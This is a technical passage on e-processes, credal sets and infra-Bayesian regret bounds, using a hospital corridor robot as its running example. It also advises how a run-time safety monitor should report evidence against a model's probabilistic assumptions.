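An e-process can do better because it doesn't have to satisfy the condition on each separate bet. Suppose the passes come in blocks of ten, with $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$ in alternate blocks, and the analyst suspects this schedule. The evidence against a fixed member is

$$E_t = \frac{L_{\text{blocks}}(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{\max_{p\in[0.2,\,0.6]} L_p(x_1,\dots,x_t)},$$

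where $L$ is the probability that each model gives to the log so far. For any one $p$, the ratio $L_{\text{blocks}}/L_p$ is the capital of a bettor against that $p$, and it can't grow on average if that $p$ is the truth. $E_t$ never exceeds the ratio for the true $p$, because the largest denominator gives the smallest ratio. It is therefore an e-process for the fixed-member reading. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as a set of simultaneous games, one against each $p$, in which only the bettor's worst result counts.

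The fixed member that does best against this schedule is 0.4. The evidence against it grows on average by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{kl}(0.2,\,0.4) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{kl}(0.6,\,0.4) \approx 0.086$$

per pass. Since $3.0/0.086$ is about 35, and choosing the best $p$ after seeing the log costs the analyst a few more passes, the evidence typically reaches 20 in 35 to 40 passes. The table follows a typical log and compares this evidence with the capital of the bettor who stakes a quarter of it at 60p on every pass.

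| Passes so far | Passes with somebody in the latest block | Evidence against a fixed member | Capital against the limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 6 | 5.6 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 6 | 31.6 | 0.012 |

*Two running tests on the same log, when the probability alternates between 0.2 and 0.6 in blocks of ten.*

The fixed-member reading has failed by pass 40. The step-by-step reading is still true because every probability was inside the interval, so any bettor at its prices has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

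The first row shows why the switching result does not apply to the e-process. Suppose $p$ were really fixed at 0.6 and only two people had stepped out in the first ten passes, which happens about 1% of the time. The e-process would be at 1, and its expected value after the next pass would be about 1.7. A test supermartingale's expected next value may never exceed its current value. But the bettor who plays only against $p = 0.6$ would already have a capital of 28, so the e-process can grow a good deal and still stay below that.

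### Bets on whole blocks

The analyst can also keep to test supermartingales by settling bets less often. Suppose the bettor compares the block schedule with $p = 0.4$ but settles only at the end of each pair of blocks, one at 0.2 and one at 0.6. If the true member is $p$, the expected factor by which the capital changes over a pair is

$$\Big[\Big(\tfrac43-\tfrac56p\Big)\Big(\tfrac23+\tfrac56p\Big)\Big]^{10}.$$

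The two brackets add up to 2, so their product is at most 1 and the bettor can't gain on average against any fixed member. This holds only at the end of a pair. After the first block alone, the expected factor under $p = 0.2$ is about 4.7, so an operator who stopped there because the capital looked high would have no guarantee.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove that bets on blocks are enough to test any hypothesis of independent draws from one unknown member of a set. They also find the fastest possible growth rate of the bettor's wealth, which for closed intervals like this one is the smallest relative entropy between the true distribution and any member of the set. If we treat each pair of blocks as a single observation, their theorem implies that no bettor can exceed a growth rate of 0.086 per pass here. The bettor has to choose blocks that contain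 a change. A bettor who settled after every ten passes, exactly when the member changes, would do no better than one who bets on single passes.

Vovk's approach limits the information differently. The bettor sees only how unusual each outcome is compared with earlier ones, not the outcome itself. Ramdas and colleagues consider this particularly powerful for sudden changes, but they note that the decision to stop must depend only on those scores. The guarantee no longer holds if an operator also reads the raw log and stops the robot because of something in it.

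### When nobody knows the schedule

A monitor rarely knows in advance how the probability will change. Ramdas and colleagues show that the numerator of an e-process can be any forecast that uses only past outcomes, including one from a complicated machine-learning model. A poor forecast makes the test less likely to detect a change but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

In the earlier corridor log, the rate rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after 500 passes. An analyst who knew neither the two probabilities nor the moment of the change could consider all 999 possible moments for a single change, forecast each pass from earlier passes on the same side of the change, and average the 999 results. After 1,000 passes, the evidence against a fixed member would be at least 1,600.

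Every such test has blind spots, however. Ramdas and colleagues built one that checks whether each outcome depends on the one before. In a simulation where the probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 outcomes, the evidence rose above $10^{20}$, although nobody had designed the test for that kind of change. Applied to records of 4,404 days in London, it also rejected the idea that rainy days come in random order. But when the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, its evidence falls to zero, because the previous outcome alone doesn't help to predict the next. No test can reliably detect a probability that differs only on the first pass.

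Recent work on e-values, the values that such evidence takes, looks for the strongest test of a composite hypothesis, one that contains more than one distribution. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) proves that, for any hypothesis and any single alternative, there is a bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of capital. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that this bet is never worse than dividing by the maximum likelihood, though it can be harder to compute. For example, on one pass, with the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 as the hypothesis and 0.7 as the alternative, both methods multiply the capital by 7/6 if somebody steps out. If nobody does, the best bet leaves 75% of the capital, while the likelihood method leaves only 37.5% because it compares the alternative with $p = 0.2$. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025) constructs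 e-processes for more general data and shows that they are optimal under certain conditions. These processes could help with sensor readings that aren't just 0 or 1.

### Random sequences for an interval

Even with an infinite log, some questions about the readings have no answer. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random for a forecast if a bettor who bets on it at the forecast's prices, without borrowing, has no strategy that a computer could carry out and that makes their capital grow without limit. Versions of this definition differ in what they require of the strategy. De Cooman and De Bock extended the definition from single probabilities to intervals. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) shows that, under some conditions on the forecasts, a definition based on statistical tests classifies the same sequences as random.

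An interval can stand in for precise forecasts that change over time, but a better forecaster can't always replace it with something more precise. De Cooman and De Bock prove that for every interval, some sequences are random for that interval but not for any computable forecasts that are more precise throughout.

The word "computable" is essential here. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022) proves that every interval of positive length has exactly the same random sequences as some precise forecast that changes over time and that no computer can calculate. In the corridor, such a forecast would be a timetable that assigns either 0.2 or 0.6 to each pass in a sufficiently patternless order.

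A bettor can't exploit the timetable, and the proof starts by supposing that a strategy made infinitely many bets that would gain on average at a probability of 0.2. The timetable's prices allow such bets only on passes where its probability is 0.6. The strategy would therefore have found an infinite series of passes that all have 0.6, which is impossible if no computer can find a pattern in the timetable. The same argument works with 0.2 and 0.6 swapped. So from some point on, the strategy makes only bets that the interval would also allow.

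So if one person insists that every pass has a precise probability and another accepts only the interval, neither can win money from the other by betting on single passes. The claim that some precise model fits the log is too weak to be useful because, as Persiau and colleagues point out, every sequence is random for the forecast that gives probability one to whatever happens next. They favour the interval because it takes only two numbers to describe, while nobody could learn a patternless timetable from a finite log. Either way, a verifier who doesn't have the timetable must allow for 0.6 on every pass.

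Some data can distinguish a timetable from the step-by-step reading, because the theorem covers only bets that the bettor settles after each pass. A timetable is a pre-set choice. For the two-day machine, a pre-set choice gave two different outcomes a probability of at most 0.56, while a history-dependent choice could raise it to 0.72. Suppose we divide the corridor log into pairs of passes, and the two outcomes differ in 72% of pairs. A bettor who buys tickets on "different" at 56p, one for each pair, would reach 20 after about 55 pairs. This would refute every timetable at once, although the step-by-step reading could still be true.

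### What a run-time monitor should report

The Safeguarded AI programme calls for monitors that check whether observations are consistent with the model. A single verdict of "consistent" or "anomalous" would not show which assumption has failed, so the monitor should report the evidence against the interval's limits separately from the evidence against a fixed member. If a proof assumes a pre-set choice, the monitor should also report the evidence against that assumption.

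If only the evidence against a fixed member is high, the operators should withdraw every estimate that assumed a fixed $p$, but they can keep the ceiling for the whole interval. If the evidence against the limits is high, they must withdraw that ceiling too.

Each figure needs a note listing the changes the test could detect. A low figure means only that these particular bets didn't pay, and it is not evidence that the model is right.

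Reports should also distinguish the current evidence from its peak. An alarm at 20 remains valid if the capital later falls, because Ville's bound covers the whole run. But the highest capital so far is not itself an e-process, so nobody may treat it as the value of the evidence today. This matters after a single change, when the evidence can rise steeply and then shrink again as the new probability comes to dominate the log. Ramdas and colleagues recommend converting the peak $y$ into

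$$F(y) = \frac{y^2\ln 2}{(1+y)\,(\ln(1+y))^2},$$

which is an e-process and never falls. A peak of 1,000 then counts as about 14.5.

Operators who run several alarms have to divide the 5% false-alarm limit among them. Two alarms with thresholds of 40 have the same total limit as one with a threshold of 20. For a fleet of 1,000 robots with one alarm each, each threshold would be 20,000. Because capital grows exponentially, this 1,000-fold increase only raises the average wait from about 140 passes to about 460 when the true frequency is 0.7.

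On the sensitivity reading, the monitor can bet against the base model. The earlier log had 12 harmful delivery runs out of 3,000. A bettor who had chosen 0.004 beforehand as the alternative to the base model's 0.001 would have multiplied their starting capital by about 2,100. If the analyst also claims that the truth lies in the contamination set with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the set's upper limit of 0.011 becomes a selling price like any other, and the 12 harmful runs are no evidence against that limit. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) develops e-value tests for hypotheses with this kind of contamination, using one distribution to represent the whole hypothesis.

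Betting directly on harm is slow, and some runs cause harm in the meantime. If the limit on harmful runs is 0.001 and the true rate is 0.003, the best bettor needs about 2,300 runs on average to reach 20, and about seven of them will cause harm. The monitor should therefore bet mainly on the assumptions behind the proof, such as how often people step out or how often the brakes respond late, because those bets can pay off before anybody gets hurt.

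## Learning a set while the distribution varies within it

The corridor's interval from 0.2 to 0.6 has so far come from the hospital's modellers. If they want to learn it from a log instead, something has to stay the same from pass to pass, or past passes would be no guide to future ones. The fixed-member reading keeps the probability itself the same. A weaker assumption is that the credal set stays the same, while nature remains free to pick any member of it on each pass. In symbols, the modellers have a list $H$ of candidate hypotheses, each with its own credal set $K_h$, and for one of them, $h^*$,

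$$P(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) \in K_{h^*} \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every history.}$$

A log can then be evidence about $h^*$, but not about which member of $K_{h^*}$ will apply next. This setup reduces to the fixed-member reading if every candidate set has a single member, and to the step-by-step reading if there is only one candidate set.

### A fixed parameter with several likelihoods

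In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) explain a model of this kind with a variant of Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds five balls, each black or white. A coin toss at the start fixes the colour of one of them, the coin ball, for all draws. Before every draw, a new administrator replaces the other four and must include at least one of each colour. The chance of drawing black is therefore between 0.4 and 0.8 if the coin ball is black, and between 0.2 and 0.6 if it is white. Someone who sees many draws can hope to learn the colour of the coin ball, but not which four balls the next administrator will choose.

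The parameter $\theta$ stands for whatever stays fixed, here the colour of the coin ball. Each value of $\theta$ comes with a set of likelihoods, the distributions that might generate any one draw. A theory of the data consists of a prior over $\theta$ and a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past draw. As in the likelihood rule for a fixed member, the learner discards every theory under which the whole log is less than $\alpha$ times as probable as under the best theory. The learner then updates the prior in each remaining theory by Bayes' rule. To forecast the next draw, the learner combines these updated beliefs about $\theta$ with the full set of likelihoods, including those that fitted past draws badly, because a new administrator is at work. The learner repeats the test after every draw, so a discarded theory can return.

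More data can make the learner less sure. If 60% of draws are black throughout and $\alpha = 0.001$, the range of probabilities for a black coin ball is wider after 20 draws than after five, because a longer log allows more extreme explanations. The range eventually narrows as the number of draws grows.

Epstein and Schneider prove that, under mild conditions on the priors, all the learner's beliefs concentrate in the long run on one value of $\theta$ if the frequencies settle and that value fits the log better than any other. Fit is measured by giving each value its most favourable likelihood for every draw. In the urn, the best-fitting value is a black coin ball if more than half of the draws are black. The learner then becomes certain of the colour, but the chance that the next ball is black can still be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, however long the log is.

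### Two candidate intervals

Suppose the modellers know only that the corridor is either quiet, with a chance between 0.1 and 0.3 that somebody steps out, or busy, with a chance between 0.5 and 0.7. By Cozman's inequality, the frequency after $n$ passes in a quiet corridor is above 0.4 with probability at most $e^{-0.02n}$, however the chance moves within its interval. The same bound applies to a frequency below 0.4 in a busy corridor. An analyst who uses 0.4 as the dividing line after 150 passes is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time. If the analyst concludes that the corridor is quiet, the ceiling on the collision probability per pass falls from 0.007 to 0.003. Further passes make the conclusion more reliable but don't lower the ceiling.

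If the intervals overlap, with 0.2 to 0.5 for quiet and 0.4 to 0.7 for busy, a frequency that stays at 0.6 still rules out a quiet corridor. But if the chance stays at 0.45, the log is consistent with both hypotheses, and no number of passes can distinguish them. A careful analyst keeps the ceiling at 0.007.

Epstein and Schneider's rule would still eliminate one of the hypotheses. If the learner lists the two without weighting them, the rule compares the highest probability each can assign to the log. The busy interval can assign at most 0.7 to each pass on which somebody stepped out and 0.6 to each pass on which nobody did. The quiet interval can assign 0.5 and 0.8. If somebody steps out at a frequency of 0.45, the quiet interval fits the log slightly better per pass, on average, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the rule discards the busy one after about 340 passes. The ceiling on the risk then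 drops to 0.005, although the risk on the next pass could be 0.007 if the corridor is busy.

Epstein and Schneider accept this consequence in their urn example. If 60% of the draws are black, one possible explanation is that the coin ball is white and every administrator chose three black balls. Their rule rejects that explanation as unlikely. This is reasonable if the administrators don't coordinate, but under the step-by-step reading, a safety analyst has no grounds for calling a long run of extreme choices unlikely.

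A third case, where one candidate interval contains the other, is the hardest for anyone who wants to learn a small set. Any log that rules out the wider interval also rules out the narrower one, so data can never justify moving from a wide set to a smaller set inside it unless the analyst adds an assumption about how the distribution varies within the set. Without one, the candidates have to be sets that don't contain each other.

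### When the best fit is the wrong hypothesis

Likelihood can mislead even when the candidate sets are separate. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (Cheng, 2022) shows this with the example of a streaming service deciding whether to recommend a film to a group of users. If the film suits the group, each user likes it with a probability between 0.6 and 1, which may differ from user to user. If it doesn't, each user likes it with probability 1/3.

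Suppose it doesn't, and 30 of the first 90 users like it, a frequency far below 0.6. The likelihood rule can still choose a probability for each user after seeing the response, so it assigns 1 to every user who liked the film and 0.6 to everyone else. This makes the observed responses about ten times as likely under the interval as under the truth, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the rule discards the truth. The service now expects at least 60% of users to like the film, but about 33% will. Cheng finds a similar failure in Bayesian updating with a uniform prior over all possible sequences of probabilities.

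Cheng's remedy is to keep every process whose average probability over the sample is close to the observed frequency. If the outcomes are independent, the frequency converges to the true process's average even when the probabilities differ, so with enough data the analyst almost surely keeps the true process. For a finite sample, the analyst can calculate an ordinary confidence interval as if the outcomes were identically distributed, then keep every process whose average lies inside it. In large samples, this method has at least the stated confidence level, because variation in the probabilities reduces the variance of the total. The variance per pass is 0.24 if $p$ is always 0.4, but averages 0.20 if $p$ alternates between 0.2 and 0.6.

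Cheng applies the method to a model of Walley's in which the probability on pass $i$ is

$$(1-\delta)\theta + \delta\psi_i,$$

where $\theta$ is fixed, $\psi_i$ can be anything from 0 to 1 on each pass, and the modeller chooses $\delta$. The candidate intervals all have width $\delta$, so none contains another. With $\delta = 0.2$ and a long log in which somebody steps out on 40% of passes, Cheng's method puts the next probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the frequency plus or minus $\delta$. Maximum likelihood gives 0.28 to 0.48. That upper limit fails if $\theta = 0.5$ and $\psi_i$ was 0 on every past pass but is 1 on the next, since the probability then jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. With 1,000 passes and 95% confidence, Cheng's interval is 0.17 to 0.63.

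Keeping the truth in the set also matters for approvals. Suppose a hospital decides by the worst case and must choose between the robot and porters whose accident rate is known. Cheng proves that the hospital does at least as well with the data as without them, in every such choice, if and only if the updated set or its convex hull contains the true distribution of future outcomes. For choices among several uncertain options, this guarantee is possible only if the data identify that distribution exactly or leave the set unchanged.

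All of this assumes that the initial list contains the true process and that outcomes are independent, which amounts to assuming that the choice of distributions is set in advance. Cheng notes that the long-run result needs only a suitable law of large numbers. The log can't establish $\delta$. It can show that 0.2 is too small, for example if people step out on 60% of passes in visiting hours and 20% at other times, but it can't show that 0.2 will be large enough next year.

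### Infra-Bayesianism

For research on AI alignment, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. The theory starts from the premise that an agent can't include an exact description of the world among its hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that a family of distributions containing such a description would be intractably large, because the physical world is far more computationally complex than the agent.

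Other learners make this worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that learns to do well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. If both players use such strategies, each faces an opponent that their hypotheses leave out.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a partial description of the world. It gives a credal set of outcome distributions for each action, and it is true as long as the real distribution always lies in that set. Which distribution in the set is the real one can depend on the whole history and the latest action. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a probability that always stays between 0.2 and 0.6 also stays between 0.1 and 0.7.

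The theory measures learning by regret. In each of $T$ rounds the agent picks an action $x_t$, nature picks a distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, and the agent sees an outcome $y_t$ and receives a reward $r(x_t,y_t)$. Then

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P\in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

$V^*$ is the reward per round that an agent that knew $h^*$ could guarantee, and the regret $R_T$ is the learner's total shortfall from that level over $T$ rounds. If $R_T$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the learner with the best action in hindsight, a common standard for adversarial problems, because in some robust decision processes regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length.

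Low regret doesn't require the agent to identify the right set. In the example of the overlapping corridor intervals, suppose the agent can also take a detour with a known collision probability of 0.0055. The lowest collision probability it can guarantee is 0.005 if the corridor is quiet and 0.0055, by taking the detour, if the corridor is busy. While the chance of meeting somebody stays at 0.45, the corridor's real risk is 0.0045, which is below both guarantees, so the agent can keep using the corridor without regret. If the chance then rises to 0.7, the agent incurs regret until it notices and takes the detour. A verifier who had promised a ceiling of 0.005 would be wrong from the first corridor pass after the rise.

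### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

With only a few actions, older algorithms for adversarial problems achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. The recent results concern large or infinite sets of actions, where the agent needs some structure that links the actions' credal sets. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a town that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. The town can learn the expected total but not the split. Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, relative to the best expected result that a constant setting can guarantee whatever the split.

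The bound requires each hypothesis to restrict only the average outcome, using linear equations such as "the two kinds of trip add up to $\theta$". Inequalities don't qualify, which excludes the corridor's intervals. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. When the outcome is a single number, linear equations either fix its average exactly or don't restrict it at all.

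Appel and Kosoy's framework covers much more general hypotheses. Its bounds depend on how much reward an agent must give up while it still can't tell the remaining hypotheses apart. They measure the distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$ by

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi} D(\mu,\nu),$$

which is zero whenever $\Phi$ contains $\Psi$, because a wide set can imitate any set inside it. If $D$ is the difference in probability, the distance from the interval 0.3 to 0.4 to the interval 0.2 to 0.6 is zero, while the distance in the other direction is 0.2.

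The upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. For robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of length $H$, the regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm, which imitates a prediction market, isn't computationally efficient.

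Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case. The actions and the outcomes each fill a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations whose solution set passes well inside the ball of outcomes. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes it considers possible and plays the action with the highest worst-case reward over that ellipsoid. If the observed average falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid, which can happen only a logarithmic number of times. Otherwise, the reward was about as good as expected. Their first version repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to $\sqrt T$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

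Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. One is to let the outcomes fill a simplex, which is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. A designer with a long list of possible accidents therefore can't count on an efficient learner.

If nature never chooses distributions from part of the true set, the learner never discovers that part. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this is harmless for regret, which counts only rewards the agent loses. But a claim about the next step can be wrong as a result, because nature may choose from that part for the first time then.

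A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ suits frequent, minor failures but offers little protection against a harm that must not happen even once. Suppose each pass through the corridor has reward −1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise, and the regret after $T$ passes is exactly $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 passes, the guarantee would then allow 100 more collisions than the best guaranteed level, or 0.01 per pass, which is more than the corridor's entire ceiling of 0.006. Reducing the allowance to 0.001 per pass would take a million passes.

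### From several environments to the next one

Often the distribution is fixed within an environment and changes only between environments. Suppose the chance that somebody steps out is constant within each hospital, and a manufacturer has measured it as 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in four of them. The manufacturer might use the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 for a fifth. After enough passes in the fifth hospital, the manufacturer can use a log from that hospital to narrow the interval, since the fixed-member reading applies inside each hospital. Until then, the guarantee depends on whether the new hospital's probability lies in the interval.

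In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) infer a credal set from several training sets, each drawn from its own distribution. They then bound the expected error of a learned model on data from a new distribution. These bounds generalise the classical ones for a single distribution. They assume that the new distribution lies in the credal set, and an analyst who uses the theory has to defend that assumption separately.

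One of their constructions fits a distribution to each training set, surrounds each with a Huber contamination set and takes the convex hull. With 5% contamination, the manufacturer's interval widens to between 0.19 and 0.62. Another sets the lower probability of each outcome to its smallest non-zero frequency in any training set, so an outcome missing from some sets still has a positive lower probability. In their example, one training set has equal numbers of 4s, 5s and 6s, and another has six 5s and two 6s. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for a 4 and 1/4 for a 6, which leaves at most 5/12 for a 5. But 5s made up three quarters of the second training set, so if 5 were the harmful outcome, the probability of harm would exceed the bound in a new environment exactly like that one.

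Exchangeability can supply part of the missing justification. If the five hospitals are like random draws from one population, the fifth is equally likely to have any rank among them. So it has a 1 in 5 chance of being busier than all four tested hospitals, and a 2 in 5 chance of being outside their range. The manufacturer would need to test 19 hospitals to reduce the chance of exceeding the upper limit to 5%. A million more passes in the same four hospitals wouldn't help, because they would only make the four estimates more precise.

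Manufacturers rarely choose test sites at random, and they may well start with the easy ones. If each of five hospitals is busier than the one before, that is evidence against exchangeability, because under exchangeability that order has a probability of only 1 in 120.

### What the combined model can guarantee

A log refutes the combined model when it refutes every candidate set. Suppose the candidate sets are the separate intervals for quiet and busy corridors, and the chance is 0.2 for 500 passes and 0.6 for the next 500. One bettor bets against the busy interval and another against the quiet one, and each stops on reaching a capital of 20. If both reach 20, the log refutes the model, because the model implies that one of the intervals is right and that the bettor against it had at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The bettor against the quiet interval can divide the initial capital among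 1,000 possible starting passes, and will then typically reach 20 about 50 passes after the change. The same log would not refute a step-by-step model with the single interval from 0.1 to 0.7.

Let $C$ contain the hypotheses that the log has not ruled out, chosen by a method that keeps the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The safety claim is that, with this probability over the log, the chance of harm on every future step is at most

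$$\max_{h\in C}\;\max_{P\in K_h} P(\text{harm}),$$

as long as $h^*$ stays the same. Data can lower this ceiling only by removing hypotheses from $C$, so the variation within $K_{h^*}$ remains however much the analyst learns.

The main objection is that such a set will be either too wide to be useful or too narrow for a new environment. Epstein and Schneider concede that their model doesn't explain which features are learnable. The modeller decides that in advance, and the decision largely determines how wide the set is. One reply is to look for structure in variation that seemed unconstrained, such as the corridor's visiting hours, and to learn a narrower set for each case.

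An infra-Bayesian reply to the worry about narrow sets is to include wide hypotheses alongside narrow ones. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The agent therefore gives up little in the long run by also considering a wide set. This argument holds for the agent's average reward but not for the verifier's ceiling, which has to come from the wide set because no log can rule out that set while a narrower one inside it survives.

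Operators can sometimes check a new environment before they rely on the learned set. Suppose the robot makes 500 passes in a new hospital at a speed too low to hurt anyone. If someone steps out in front of it on fewer than 54% of those passes, the operators can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of this happening in that hospital is at most 0.6, and then let the robot run at full speed. This assumes that the chance is constant within the hospital and that people step out in front of a fast robot no more often than a slow one.
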